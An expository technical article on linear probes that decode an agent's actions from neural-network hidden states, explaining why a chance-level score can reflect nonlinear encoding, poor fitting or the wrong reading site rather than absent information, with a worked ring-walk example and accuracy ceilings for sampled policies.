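# Linear probing of action identity in a network's hidden state: telling a failed decoder from absent information

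## What a linear probe of an action measures, and four reasons it can fail

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regressor trained to predict a chosen property from a neural network's internal activations. Here the property is an action, such as the move a game-playing program makes or the tool a language model calls. If the probe predicts the action well, the activations carry information about it. Performance no better than guessing is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a faulty method can produce the same score when the information is present.

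### An agent and its hidden state

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid, and one wrong push can make it unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban on an 8-by-8 board. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stands still. The network takes in an encoded description of the board, passes it through three layers that also keep a memory of earlier steps, and outputs one number for each action. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. The agent's policy is the resulting mapping from what it has observed to the probability of each action. During training the agent sampled its actions from these probabilities, and afterwards it always took the most likely one.

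A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes. A hidden state is the vector of activations in one layer at one moment. Each layer of the Sokoban agent keeps 32 activations for each of the 64 squares, so its hidden state has 2,048 entries. Action identity is a class label for which of the available actions the agent took, or a vector if actions are continuous, like the torques on a robot's joints.

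To build a dataset, the researcher runs the agent and stores the hidden state at each step with the action taken. The network's weights stay frozen throughout, so fitting the probe does not change the activations.

### The probe

For $K$ possible actions and a hidden state $h$ with $d$ entries, the linear probe computes

$$p(a \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where $A$ is a $K \times d$ matrix and $b$ a vector of $K$ offsets. Each action has its own row of weights in $A$, and its score is the weighted sum of the activations plus its offset. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid h_i)$, which is the average penalty for giving a low probability to the action that the agent actually took. The researcher then counts how often the highest-scoring action is the right one on steps that played no part in the training. For five actions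 and the whole state of one Sokoban layer, the probe has a little over ten thousand adjustable numbers.

A linear probe scores each action with a weighted sum of the hidden state, so its boundary between any two actions is a hyperplane, the many-dimensional version of a straight line. The probe can distinguish "up" from "left" only as well as a hyperplane can separate the two sets of hidden states.

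For continuous actions the usual choice is ridge regression, which minimises $\sum_i \lVert a_i - (Ah_i + b)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert^2$. The second term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. The score for each coordinate $j$ of the action is

$$R^2_j = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_{ij} - \hat{a}_{ij})^2}{\sum_i (a_{ij} - \bar{a}_j)^2},$$

with $\hat{a}_{ij}$ the prediction and $\bar{a}_j$ the mean. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the mean every time, and a bad probe can fall below 0 on new data. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) builds its action scores from the same two sums on test data, although the probe there is a small neural network and not a ridge regression.

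Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name and standard form of linear probing in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points. Their probes predicted the class of the picture, but they noted that other labels would also work. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) traces the idea to 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings (vectors that represent words).

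Comparisons between layers, models or variables are more reliable when the researcher fixes the probe's form, settings and training budget in advance and refits only the weights $A$ and $b$ each time. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses one regularised logistic regression with the same penalty setting at every layer of a language model. If the researcher tuned the probe separately for each layer, a difference between two layers might reflect the tuning. A larger probe may also learn the task by itself, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes, so that a high score reflects the probe more than the network. Control tasks, which use random labels, are designed to detect this. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) keeps its probe linear to avoid adding much predictive capacity,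 and varies only the strength of the penalty, which is chosen without using the test data.

If every probe uses the same training recipe, a regularization penalty that suits one layer may be far too strong for another whose activations are on a smaller scale. The probe will then score badly on that layer even if the layer contains the information about the action.

### Information, and what processing does to it

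Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the action $a$ and the hidden state $h$ it is

$$I(a;h) = \mathrm{Ent}(a) - \mathrm{Ent}(a \mid h),$$

where $\mathrm{Ent}(a) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$ is the uncertainty about the action in bits, and $\mathrm{Ent}(a \mid h)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the state is known. Four equally frequent moves carry 2 bits. If the state settles the move, the mutual information is 2 bits. If the state always rules out two moves and leaves the other two equally likely, it is 1 bit, and if the move frequencies are the same whatever the state, it is 0. Nothing in the definition limits the decoder, which may be as elaborate as one likes. (What a stated family of decoders can extract is a separate quantity, usable information.)

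Belinkov describes training a probe as a way to estimate mutual information. Over the full distribution of states, a probe's cross-entropy in bits can never fall below $\mathrm{Ent}(a \mid h)$, so $\mathrm{Ent}(a)$ minus the probe's cross-entropy is a lower bound on $I(a;h)$. A good score on enough new data therefore shows that information is present. But a probe with a cross-entropy of 2 bits on the four moves gives a lower bound of zero, so $I(a;h)$ could be anything from 0 to 2 bits.

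By the data-processing inequality, processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$. So in a network where each layer computes only from the one before, a deeper layer cannot hold more information about an image's class than a shallower one. Alain and Bengio started from this result, and found that linear probes still did better on deeper layers. In one example, a linear probe on images of handwritten digits had an error of 8%, and passing the images through random, untrained layers reduced it to 2%. The layers rearranged the information already in the images so that a linear boundary could separate the digits better.

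In a world model, a network that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action, the action is an input, and later layers that compute only from earlier ones can preserve it or lose it. In an agent, the action is the output. Suppose that everything in the observation that influences the action passes through one layer. The inequality, applied to the chain from observation to hidden state to action, then implies that the hidden state holds at least as much information about the action as the observation does, so this information can be wholly absent from the layer only if the observation has none either. Many networks have no such bottleneck where the researcher looks. In the Sokoban agent, extra connections carry the encoded board directly to every layer and to the output stage, so the state of a single layer may lack something that reaches the action by another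 route.

### Four explanations of a chance-level score

Suppose that a fixed linear probe predicts the agent's move no better than the frequencies of the moves would allow.

The hidden state may not contain the action. If an agent samples its move at random, it does so after the last layer, so no earlier activation contains the outcome. An early layer may also contain only a description of the board because the network has not yet computed which move to make, though that description may be enough to predict the move.

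A probe can also fail because the action is present but no linear rule can read it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black discs from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the labels were instead "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, linear probes reached 99% at the fourth layer. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. Colour is therefore an exclusive-or of ownership and turn, which no weighted sum of the two can compute. The survey also cites recurrent networks that store an item's position in a sequence as concentric shells, which a linear probe cannot separate because no flat boundary divides an inner shell from the one around it.

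In other cases the hidden state encodes the action linearly, but the experiment fails to detect it. An indexing error may pair each state with the previous step's action. A probe with ten thousand weights can fit a few hundred training examples perfectly and fail on new ones. Too strong a penalty on the weights shrinks them all towards zero, so the probe predicts little more than the overall action frequencies. Alain and Bengio point out that fitting a softmax probe is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a false minimum. But the probe can still fail because of wrong labels, scarce data or training that stops too soon.

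Finally, the network may hold the action at another layer, position or moment. Bush and colleagues also trained a Sokoban agent with nine layers and probed it for the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square. The agent robustly represented that direction only at layers 8 and 9, so someone who probed only layer 3 might have reported a failure. In language models, the position in the text matters as well. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) acknowledges that reading the last token (the last word or word fragment) at two fixed layers can discard earlier information that predicts the outcome. Even at the right layer, the probe may receive too few of the features. In one large image network, Alain and Bengio gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen features, although at one point in the network there were 426,320 to choose from.

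A low score alone is not enough to tell which of these explanations is correct. Belinkov quotes early studies that took low accuracy as a sign that the property was missing, though one added that the network might encode it in a form that is not useful. More recent work is more careful but often considers only two of the four explanations. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* says the information may be either not captured or not linearly accessible. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that the information is absent or the probe is not expressive enough, and they list inferring "not encoded" from low accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing. Neither pair includes a bad fit or a wrong reading site, though these are the researcher's own mistakes and often easier to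 check.

Bush and colleagues trained probes on the whole state of a layer to predict the action that the agent would take $n$ steps later, for $n$ from 1 to 10. These probes did only slightly better than probes that received just the board, and Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent does not linearly represent its future actions as a sequence. That inference would be weak without a second result from the same states. Far smaller probes, with 160 weights each, predicted the direction in which the agent would later move onto individual squares, and beat the corresponding baseline by a wide margin. The activations therefore held information that linear probes could read, which counts against a wholesale failure of the data or the site. This does not quite rule out a bad fit, since the whole-state probe has 64 times as many weights to estimate. A linear rule would also be unlikely to get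 the action five steps ahead from a map of directions, because that requires starting at the agent's square and following the directions from square to square. Bush and colleagues add that it is usually unclear which planned path the agent will take.

### Decodable, represented, used

An action is decodable from a hidden state if a stated family of decoders predicts it above a stated baseline on new data. Decodability is a property of the state and the decoder together, and it is all that a probe's score measures directly.

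To say that the network represents the action in a simple geometric form, such as one direction in activation space per action, is a further claim. Lee and colleagues define a linear representation as the existence of an affine map (a matrix and an offset, as in the probe) whose expected error stays within a set tolerance for one model, location, feature and distribution of inputs. By that definition, a good enough linear probe shows that a linear representation exists, while a bad one shows only that a particular search did not find the map. The definition is fairly permissive. A linear probe on raw images of digits is right 92% of the time, though few people would say that the pixels are organised around digits. Similarly, some language models lay out the days of the week in a circle. A straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the rest, so a linear probe could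 name the day even though the underlying shape is a circle rather than seven separate directions.

Testing whether the network uses the information in later computation requires an intervention. Bush and colleagues added the vectors that their probes had learned to the Sokoban agent's state, in levels where the agent would normally take a short route. Adding them at the first layer made the agent take the long route in 94.6% of levels, compared with 33.7% for random vectors of similar size. The layer where probes are most accurate may not be the layer where interventions work best. In the nine-layer agent, probes for the direction of box pushes were somewhat more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but interventions worked much better at layer 6. Bush and colleagues suspect that the agent stores these plans at several layers but alters them at only one. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before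 Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026), which probes language-model agents just before they act, includes no such test, so it describes its claims as predictive rather than causal.

A probe may also miss information that can affect the network's output. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which researchers extract from a language model's activations on examples of a task and add back in to make the model perform that task. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vector steered the output even though every decoder tried, including a non-linear one, failed to recover the answer. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network does not use information about an action. Steering shows only that later layers respond to the added vector, not that the network ordinarily relies on it.

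## A small example in which the right answer is known

Nobody knows in advance how much information a trained network's hidden state contains about an action, so a chance-level probe score can't be checked against a known answer. In the following constructed example, the answer can be calculated. An agent is equally likely to be in any of eight cells, which form a ring and are numbered 0 to 7. Whatever its cell, it steps right (to the next number, with 0 following 7) or left with probability 1/2 each. That makes 16 possible transitions, each with probability 1/16. The hidden state is a one-hot code of position, with a 1 in the entry for the agent's cell and a 0 in each of the other seven. The probe has to tell right steps from left steps.

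### The new position alone

Suppose that the hidden state codes only the cell that the agent has just entered. The agent can reach cell 3 by stepping right from cell 2 or left from cell 4, and both have probability 1/16, so

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{new}=3) = \frac{1/16}{1/16 + 1/16} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The same holds for every cell. The action is therefore independent of the hidden state, and the mutual information is zero. On new data, any decoder will be right half the time on average, and its cross-entropy can't fall below 1 bit. A larger decoder can only fit chance patterns in the training sample.

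This result depends on both the code and where the agent starts. If the agent always started in cell 0, its new cell would be 1 or 7, and the same eight entries would reveal the action completely.

### Both positions

Now let the hidden state hold the old position followed by the new one, the same layout researchers use when they decode an action from two successive states of a world model. Two of the 16 entries are 1, and together they determine the action, so the mutual information between the hidden state and the action is 1 bit.

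But no single entry helps identify the action. The entry for "old cell 3" is 1 on two transitions, one to the right and one to the left, and so is the entry for "new cell 3". If $a = +1$ means right and $a = -1$ means left, every entry has zero correlation with $a$. *Inter-synaptic learning of combination rules in a cortical network model* describes the same structure in behavioural tasks where each context and each stimulus is paired equally often with both responses, so that only their combination identifies the response.

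With two actions, the softmax probe reduces to logistic regression on a single score,

$$s = u_{\text{old}} + v_{\text{new}} + b,$$

where $u_{\text{old}}$ is the weight for the old cell, $v_{\text{new}}$ the weight for the new cell and $b$ the offset. The probe predicts right if $s$ is positive. Its penalty on a transition, in bits, is $\log_2(1 + e^{-as})$, which is small if $as$ is large and positive, 1 if $s = 0$, and large if the probe is confidently wrong.

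Because every entry is uncorrelated with the action, and right and left are equally frequent, the average of $as$ over the 16 transitions is zero for any choice of weights. The penalty is a convex function of $as$, and the average of a convex function is never below its value at the average. So the mean penalty of any linear probe is at least $\log_2(1 + e^0) = 1$ bit. A probe with all weights at zero achieves this minimum by giving each action a probability of one half. (Adding a constant to all the old-cell weights and subtracting it from all the new-cell weights changes no score, but even a slight penalty on the size of the weights makes all-zero weights the only optimum.) With unlimited data, logistic regression therefore recovers 0 of the 1 bit available, so the usable information for the linear family is zero.

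A linear rule can correctly predict the action on 14 of the 16 transitions, or 87.5%. The rule subtracts the old cell's number from the new cell's number, so $v_j = j$, $u_i = -i$ and $b = 0$. It gives $+1$ for an ordinary step right and $-1$ for an ordinary step left. It is wrong only where the numbering wraps around, because the step right from 7 to 0 scores $-7$ and the step left from 0 to 7 scores $+7$.

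No linear rule does better. To see why, list the eight transitions that start in an even cell, in an order where each shares a cell with the next:

| Transition | Action | Score (each plus $b$) | New number minus old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | right | $u_0 + v_1$ | +1 |
| 2 → 1 | left | $u_2 + v_1$ | −1 |
| 2 → 3 | right | $u_2 + v_3$ | +1 |
| 4 → 3 | left | $u_4 + v_3$ | −1 |
| 4 → 5 | right | $u_4 + v_5$ | +1 |
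| 6 → 5 | left | $u_6 + v_5$ | −1 |
| 6 → 7 | right | $u_6 + v_7$ | +1 |
| 0 → 7 | left | $u_0 + v_7$ | +7 |

The last transition shares old cell 0 with the first, so the list closes into a cycle. Each weight appears once in a right step and once in a left step, so the four right scores and the four left scores have the same sum whatever the weights (4 in the last column). A rule that classified all eight transitions correctly would need positive scores for the right steps and zero or negative scores for the left steps, and then the sums could not be equal. Every linear rule therefore makes at least one mistake in this cycle. The eight transitions from odd cells form a second cycle with the same property, so every linear rule makes at least two mistakes in all.

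The smallest case of this argument is the exclusive-or of two binary inputs. *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (Seilkhan and Taizhanov, 2026) derives a contradiction from the four inequalities that a correct linear rule would have to satisfy. The cycle in this case has four members, so the best linear rule classifies three of them correctly.

The proof places no restriction on $u$ and $v$. They could be any functions of the old and new cell, so it would not help to replace the one-hot code with cell numbers, or with points on a circle, as long as the two positions stay in separate entries. What the probe needs is products of old and new entries. Write $x_i$ for the old-cell entries and $y_j$ for the new-cell entries, and count cell numbers around the ring. Then

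$$s = \sum_i x_i\, y_{i+1} - \sum_i x_i\, y_{i-1}$$

is $+1$ on every right step and $-1$ on every left step, so it gets all 16. This is a bilinear probe, linear in each position separately but not in the two together. A small neural network can also build such combinations for itself. On noisy exclusive-or data with 100 points per cluster, Seilkhan and Taizhanov found that a network with one hidden layer reached perfect test accuracy, while logistic regression failed.

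A linear probe is enough if an earlier part of the system has already combined the two inputs. Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023), in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, trained mice on a virtual-reality maze task with an exclusive-or structure. A mouse saw a black or white cue, ran through a short delay, and then saw black walls on one side and white on the other. It earned a reward by turning towards the remembered colour. Neither the remembered colour nor the wall layout predicts the correct turn on its own. The researchers found neurons in posterior cortex that responded to combinations of the two. A linear decoder could read the correct turn from neurons like these, but not from a population in which each neuron responded to only the remembered colour or only the wall layout.

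### The best linear rule and the fitted one

On the ring with both positions, the best linear rule is 87.5% accurate, but the trained linear probe is no better than a coin toss. Training reaches the true minimum of the cross-entropy, so the optimiser doesn't cause this gap.

The cause is that training minimises cross-entropy, while the researcher measures accuracy. Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, but cross-entropy penalises confident ones more. The index rule makes 14 correct predictions with a score of size 1 and two wrong ones with a score of size 7, so the two groups have equal total scores ($14 \times 1 = 2 \times 7$). Used unscaled in logistic regression, the rule has a mean penalty of about 1.66 bits, worse than the 1 bit for always giving even odds. Because the totals are equal, scaling the rule down brings the penalty closer to 1 bit but never below it.

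A different convex loss doesn't solve the problem, because the argument from averages applies to all of them. The hinge loss of support vector machines, $\max(0, 1 - as)$, comes closest. It is 0 on the 14 correct transitions and 8 on each of the two wrong ones, which averages exactly 1, the same as for zero weights. A rule that is right 87.5% of the time therefore has the same hinge loss as zero weights, and with any penalty on the weights, its total loss is higher.

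A larger ring widens the gap. With 100 cells, the index rule is right on 198 of 200 transitions (99%), while logistic regression still recovers 0 bits.

A fitted linear rule can also do worse than chance. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, proved that for any convex loss there are data on which some linear rule makes very few errors while the rule that minimises the loss is wrong almost everywhere. Their construction needs only one feature. Suppose that 90% of the examples lie very near zero, at $+0.05$ if positive and $-0.05$ if negative, and the other 10% lie at $-1$ if positive and $+1$ if negative. The rule "above zero means positive" is right on 90%. But a weight $w$ on the feature gives an average signed score of $0.9 \times 0.05w - 0.1w = -0.055w$, so logistic regression fits a negative $w$ and gets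 90% wrong. Researchers minimise a convex loss anyway because, as Ben-David and colleagues note, finding the linear rule with the fewest errors is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is likely to exist.

These are worst cases, and the gap is smaller on better-behaved data. Let OPT be the error rate of the best linear rule. Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins*, gave conditions under which gradient descent on the logistic loss reaches error of order $\sqrt{\text{OPT}}$, up to logarithmic factors. Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, showed that those conditions can't guarantee anything better. They constructed a distribution on which the exact minimiser of the logistic loss has error of at least $\sqrt{\text{OPT}}/(60\pi)$, even with unlimited data. This bound exceeds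 OPT only when OPT is below about 0.003%. They also proved that if the density of the data changes smoothly with direction, logistic regression comes within a roughly logarithmic factor of OPT. That result doesn't cover the ring, which has 16 isolated points and no smooth density. Hidden states in real networks are noisier than the ring but may still form clusters, so it is hard to say how often a probe misses a good linear rule for this reason.

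With a finite sample, some transitions occur more often than others, so the fitted weights on the ring are small but not exactly zero. To a first approximation, the probe is right on the transitions that were more frequent than average within their cycle and wrong on the rest, so its accuracy on fresh data varies around 50%. If the researcher splits a balanced dataset into training and test parts, transitions that are too frequent in one part are too rare in the other, and test accuracy tends to fall below 50%. Some linear probes in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a forum post, also did worse than chance. When a commenter asked why, the author traced this to a similar dependence between the two parts of a small dataset.

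Leaving out whole transitions makes the effect extreme. If a probe trains on 15 of the 16 transitions, the cycle with the gap no longer closes, so the probe can fit its seven remaining members, giving each a positive value of $as$. But the values around a full cycle always add up to zero, so the value for the missing transition must be negative, and the probe misclassifies it. Leaving out each transition in turn therefore gives an accuracy of 0%. *Supervised Learning and Anti-learning of Colorectal Cancer Classes and Survival Rates* (2013) describes the same outcome for exclusive-or, where a learner shown three of the four cases always gets the fourth wrong. Its claim covers any machine learning method, which is too broad, because a method restricted to the right kind of rule would succeed. *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-learning Datasets* (2020) found that on larger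 exclusive-or problems the accuracy of a support vector machine fell well below 50% as the number of cross-validation folds rose. A score far below chance can therefore indicate that the action is present in combinations of features.

### The same walk on an open line

Now the ring is replaced by a line that continues past both ends. The agent starts in one of the cells 0 to 7 and steps right or left as before, so it may finish anywhere from $-1$ to 8. The hidden state consists of two numbers, the old coordinate and the new one. New minus old is now $+1$ for every right step and $-1$ for every left step, a rule that logistic regression learns easily. With a logit of five times this difference, the mean penalty is about 0.01 bits, so the probe recovers 99% of the information.

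One-hot codes would work on the open line too, because the chains of transitions no longer close into cycles. The difference therefore comes from cutting the ring, not from switching to coordinates. Cutting the ring also changes the first case. An agent that finishes at $-1$ or 0 must have stepped left, and one that finishes at 7 or 8 must have stepped right, so the new position alone now gives a quarter of a bit about the action and allows 62.5% accuracy.

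Even in this example, training can fail to find the rule. Suppose the probe is a ridge regression with penalty strength $\lambda$, and the squared error is averaged over the transitions. With no penalty, its weights are $-1$ and $+1$, which cancel the position that the two coordinates share and leave only the step. The penalty shrinks the old coordinate's weight more than the new one's, so the position no longer cancels completely. For $\lambda$ below 2.1, the probe still gets all 16 transitions right. At $\lambda = 10$ it gets 12 right, and as $\lambda$ grows further the count falls to 10, no better than with the new position alone.

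The claim that "the action is not linearly decodable" could therefore mean that no linear rule predicts the action, or that a particular training procedure found no such rule. The first meaning covers every possible set of weights, so it needs an argument like the one from cycles. A low probe score directly supports only the second. On the ring, no linear rule is perfect but at least one beats chance, and the probe's 50% score establishes neither fact. On the line, a perfect linear rule exists, but a probe trained with too strong a penalty would still get a mediocre score.

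*Compressed Computation* (2025) analyses a small artificial network in which linear readouts can recover both an input feature and its exclusive-or with a second feature. The largest weight in the readout for the single feature is 4, while the exclusive-or needs one of about 13. Under a typical penalty on large weights, a probe that could use either will favour the single feature. The penalty would also make the exclusive-or harder for a researcher to find, even though a linear readout for it exists.

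## Choosing the action, the moment and the best score possible

In the ring example, the probe's target was an action the agent had already taken. A researcher could instead target the action the agent is about to take. The same hidden state may contain one and not the other, so the meaning of a chance-level score depends on which action the researcher targets and when they read the state.

### Before, after and between

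Let $h_t$ be the hidden state after the network processes observation $o_t$ and before the agent acts. The agent then takes action $a_t$, the environment returns $o_{t+1}$, and the network computes $h_{t+1}$.

One option is to decode the next action, $a_t$, from $h_t$. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) trains one such probe for each of the four moves. Each probe is applied to every square separately, so it can run on boards of any size, and it should output 1 on every square if its move comes next. This target is demanding because the probe can succeed only if the network spreads its decision over the whole board.

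At this moment the state can hold the network's preferences among the actions, but not the result of a random draw that comes later. Those preferences may still be forming. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied runs its layers three times for every move. When they made it stand still for five steps at the start of an episode, its decoded plan matched its later path better after the fifteenth run than after the first. A probe that reads the state after the first run may therefore score lower than one that reads the same network after a later run.

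Language models that reason in text before acting show a larger effect. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a model that decides whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. They scored linear probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random "speak" case above a random "silent" one, so 0.5 is chance. Before the model began to reason, the score was 0.664, barely above the 0.631 of a classifier given only the conversation's word frequencies. The probe score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through three quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. By then the model had written out its reasoning, so the late probe may partly have read the decision from that text. A probe on a version that Mendi and Bent had trained to answer without reasoning scored 0.997 at the prompt, so the low early score came from how the first model reached its decision, not from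 the probe's position.

Another option is to decode the last action, $a_t$, from $h_{t+1}$. Here the network's wiring matters. Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, compare several ways of feeding an agent's last action into its recurrent state, and note that some published agents seem to leave it out. If the network receives the action, a successful probe shows only that the network kept one of its inputs. If it doesn't, the network learns of the action only through the next observation, and $h_{t+1}$ is a function of $h_t$ and $o_{t+1}$. By Bayes' rule,

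$$P(a_t \mid h_t, o_{t+1}) \propto P(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

Suppose the agent stands in a corner, with walls above it and to its left. "Up" and "left" both leave the board unchanged, so the second factor is the same for both and the new observation can't separate them. If the policy gave the two moves equal probability, no decoder of $h_{t+1}$ can tell them apart better than chance. If the policy preferred "up" by three to one, a decoder can use that preference, provided $h_{t+1}$ still encodes it, but $h_{t+1}$ holds no further information about which of the two moves the agent made.

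Ring World, one of the environments that Schlegel and colleagues used, is similar to the earlier example. An agent moves clockwise or anticlockwise at random around a ring of ten cells and observes a single bit, which is on in only one cell. Because the moves are random, no probe can predict the next one from the hidden state with better than 50% accuracy. A network that receives its last action can store it, and in plots of such networks' hidden states, the points separated by last action. But if a frozen network doesn't receive the action, its hidden state contains no information about the last move once the agent has visited the marked cell. This is because any path since the agent's latest visit to that cell before the last move has a mirror image that is equally likely, produces the same bits and ends with the opposite move.

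Leaving the action out of the network's input is sometimes harmless. Schlegel and colleagues found that in a T-shaped maze, where the agent only had to remember a cue, one type of recurrent network did best without the action input. When the agent also had to keep track of which way it was facing, networks without that input failed to learn the task.

The researcher can also decode the action from both states, $h_t$ and $h_{t+1}$. This is the inverse-dynamics problem, and it is often much easier than predicting the next action. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a network to infer the keypresses and mouse movements in recorded Minecraft play from frames before and after each action. It reached 90.6% accuracy on keypresses and an $R^2$ of 0.97 on mouse movements. It needed about a hundredth as much data as a model that predicted the next action from past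 frames. Baker and colleagues attribute this to the game's mechanics being far simpler than the range of things a person might choose to do. Their decoder was a large network trained on video, so the result doesn't show that a linear probe on two frozen states would do as well. Success would also show only that the pair of states reveals the action. On the ring, the pair determined the move even though the new position alone contained no information about it.

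Some networks receive the true action partway through a step. *Action-Conditional Recurrent Kalman Networks For Forward and Inverse Dynamics Learning* (2020) describes a model that predicts a robot's action before receiving the action the robot executed. A probe that reads the state after this feedback could simply recover its label from the action the network was just given.

### The ceiling for a random policy

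If the agent samples its actions, even a perfect decoder of the state before the draw will often be wrong. Suppose that the hidden state $h$ fixes the policy's probabilities $\pi(a \mid h)$. A decoder that guesses action $g(h)$ is right with probability $\pi(g(h) \mid h)$, which can't exceed the largest of the action probabilities. Averaging over states gives the ceiling,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_h\left[\max_a \pi(a \mid h)\right].$$

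Take four equally common kinds of state, each favouring a different one of four actions. The favoured action has probability 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each. The best decoder always names the favoured action and is right 70% of the time. Overall, each action has frequency $\frac{1}{4}(0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.25$, so the majority baseline is 25%. The uncertainty about the action is 2 bits before the state is known, and

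$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 3 \times 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 1.36 \text{ bits}$$

afterwards. The state therefore carries about 0.64 bits about the action, and a probe with 70% accuracy and a cross-entropy of 1.36 bits has extracted all of it.

A state in an earlier layer may not determine the policy's probabilities. If it only identifies which of two pairs contains the current kind, the action probabilities given the state are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, so the ceiling for that layer falls to 40% and the information to 0.28 bits. In general, merging situations averages their probabilities, and the largest entry of an average is never greater than the average of the largest entries. The policy's ceiling is therefore an upper limit for every layer that the researcher reads before the action is drawn.

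A probe's score should be read relative to the ceiling $C$. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) scores a probe by the fraction of the gap between the majority baseline and perfect accuracy that it closes, $(\text{acc} - \text{maj})/(1 - \text{maj})$. This suits the paper's target, the true state of a small hidden machine in the environment, because a perfect score is at least conceivable there. For the four-action policy, a perfect decoder would score only 0.6, because its accuracy is limited to $C = 0.70$. Replacing the 1 in the denominator with $C$ corrects this, and a probe with 55% accuracy then scores $(0.55 - 0.25)/(0.70 - 0.25)$, or two thirds.

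This correction can't help if the ceiling and the majority baseline coincide. Suppose an agent has two actions and chooses the first with probability 0.9 in half of its states and 0.5 in the other half. Always guessing the first action is right 70% of the time, and so is the best possible decoder. But the state still carries about 0.15 bits of information about the action, because it shows how confident the guess should be. Accuracy would miss this information, while cross-entropy could detect it, so researchers should report both.

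To estimate the ceiling, the researcher logs the policy's probabilities at every step and averages the largest one over the test set. The logged probabilities must be the ones from which the actions were sampled. For example, Schlegel and colleagues' maze agents acted at random 10% of the time during training. With four actions, the top-ranked action then has probability $0.9 + 0.1/4 = 0.925$, however far the network ranks it above the others. Test scores also vary by chance. With 1,000 independent test steps and a ceiling of 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a score of 72% could easily be chance. A score of 80% would suggest that the state was recorded after the action was sampled or that the logged probabilities are wrong.

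The simplest way to raise the best possible score is to have the agent always take its most likely action, as Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) did in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The best possible score for predicting the next action is then 100% wherever the state fixes the policy's probabilities. However, this also changes which situations the agent meets, and its actions no longer show its second choices.

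### A linear decoder that already exists

Many policies compute their logits, the numbers that go into the softmax, as an affine function of the last hidden state, $Wh + c$. The linear probe has the same form, $\mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$, so setting $A = W$ and $b = c$ makes it identical to the policy. The probe then reaches the highest possible accuracy and, if the agent samples its actions from the policy's softmax probabilities, the lowest possible cross-entropy. A linear decoder therefore exists at this layer, and the researcher can write it down without training.

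If a fitted probe does much worse there, the fault must lie in the data or the fitting, and testing the policy's own weights on the same data helps to show which. If they predict the logged actions at the ceiling and the fitted probe doesn't, the dataset is sound and the fitting has failed. If they also do badly, the states and labels probably don't match. The gap on the ring, where the best linear rule was 87.5% accurate and logistic regression recovered nothing, can't arise here for a sampled policy. The probe can represent the true action probabilities, and cross-entropy is lowest at those probabilities, so an unpenalised probe will converge to them with enough data.

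The argument holds only for the exact vector that the final affine map receives. It doesn't apply to any single layer of the Sokoban agent, because the encoded board also reaches the output stage by a separate connection. Dividing the logits by a constant temperature keeps them affine, but blocking illegal moves may not, since the set of blocked moves changes between states. A language model's output map scores tokens, so the argument applies to a choice between tools only where a single token determines the choice.

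A high score at the last layer is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show whether the action can be decoded from earlier layers. Researchers who want to decode more than the current action may avoid the last layer. To predict one agent's next five moves, Chung and colleagues used its final convolutional layer (the last stage of its image processing) because they thought later layers might hold only what the agent needs for its current action and its estimate of future reward.

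### What the observation gives away

A probe can also succeed because the action is obvious from the input. If a Sokoban player stands in a corridor with one sensible exit, any hidden state that preserves the board lets a decoder predict the move. The observation baseline measures this by giving a decoder the network's input instead of its hidden state.

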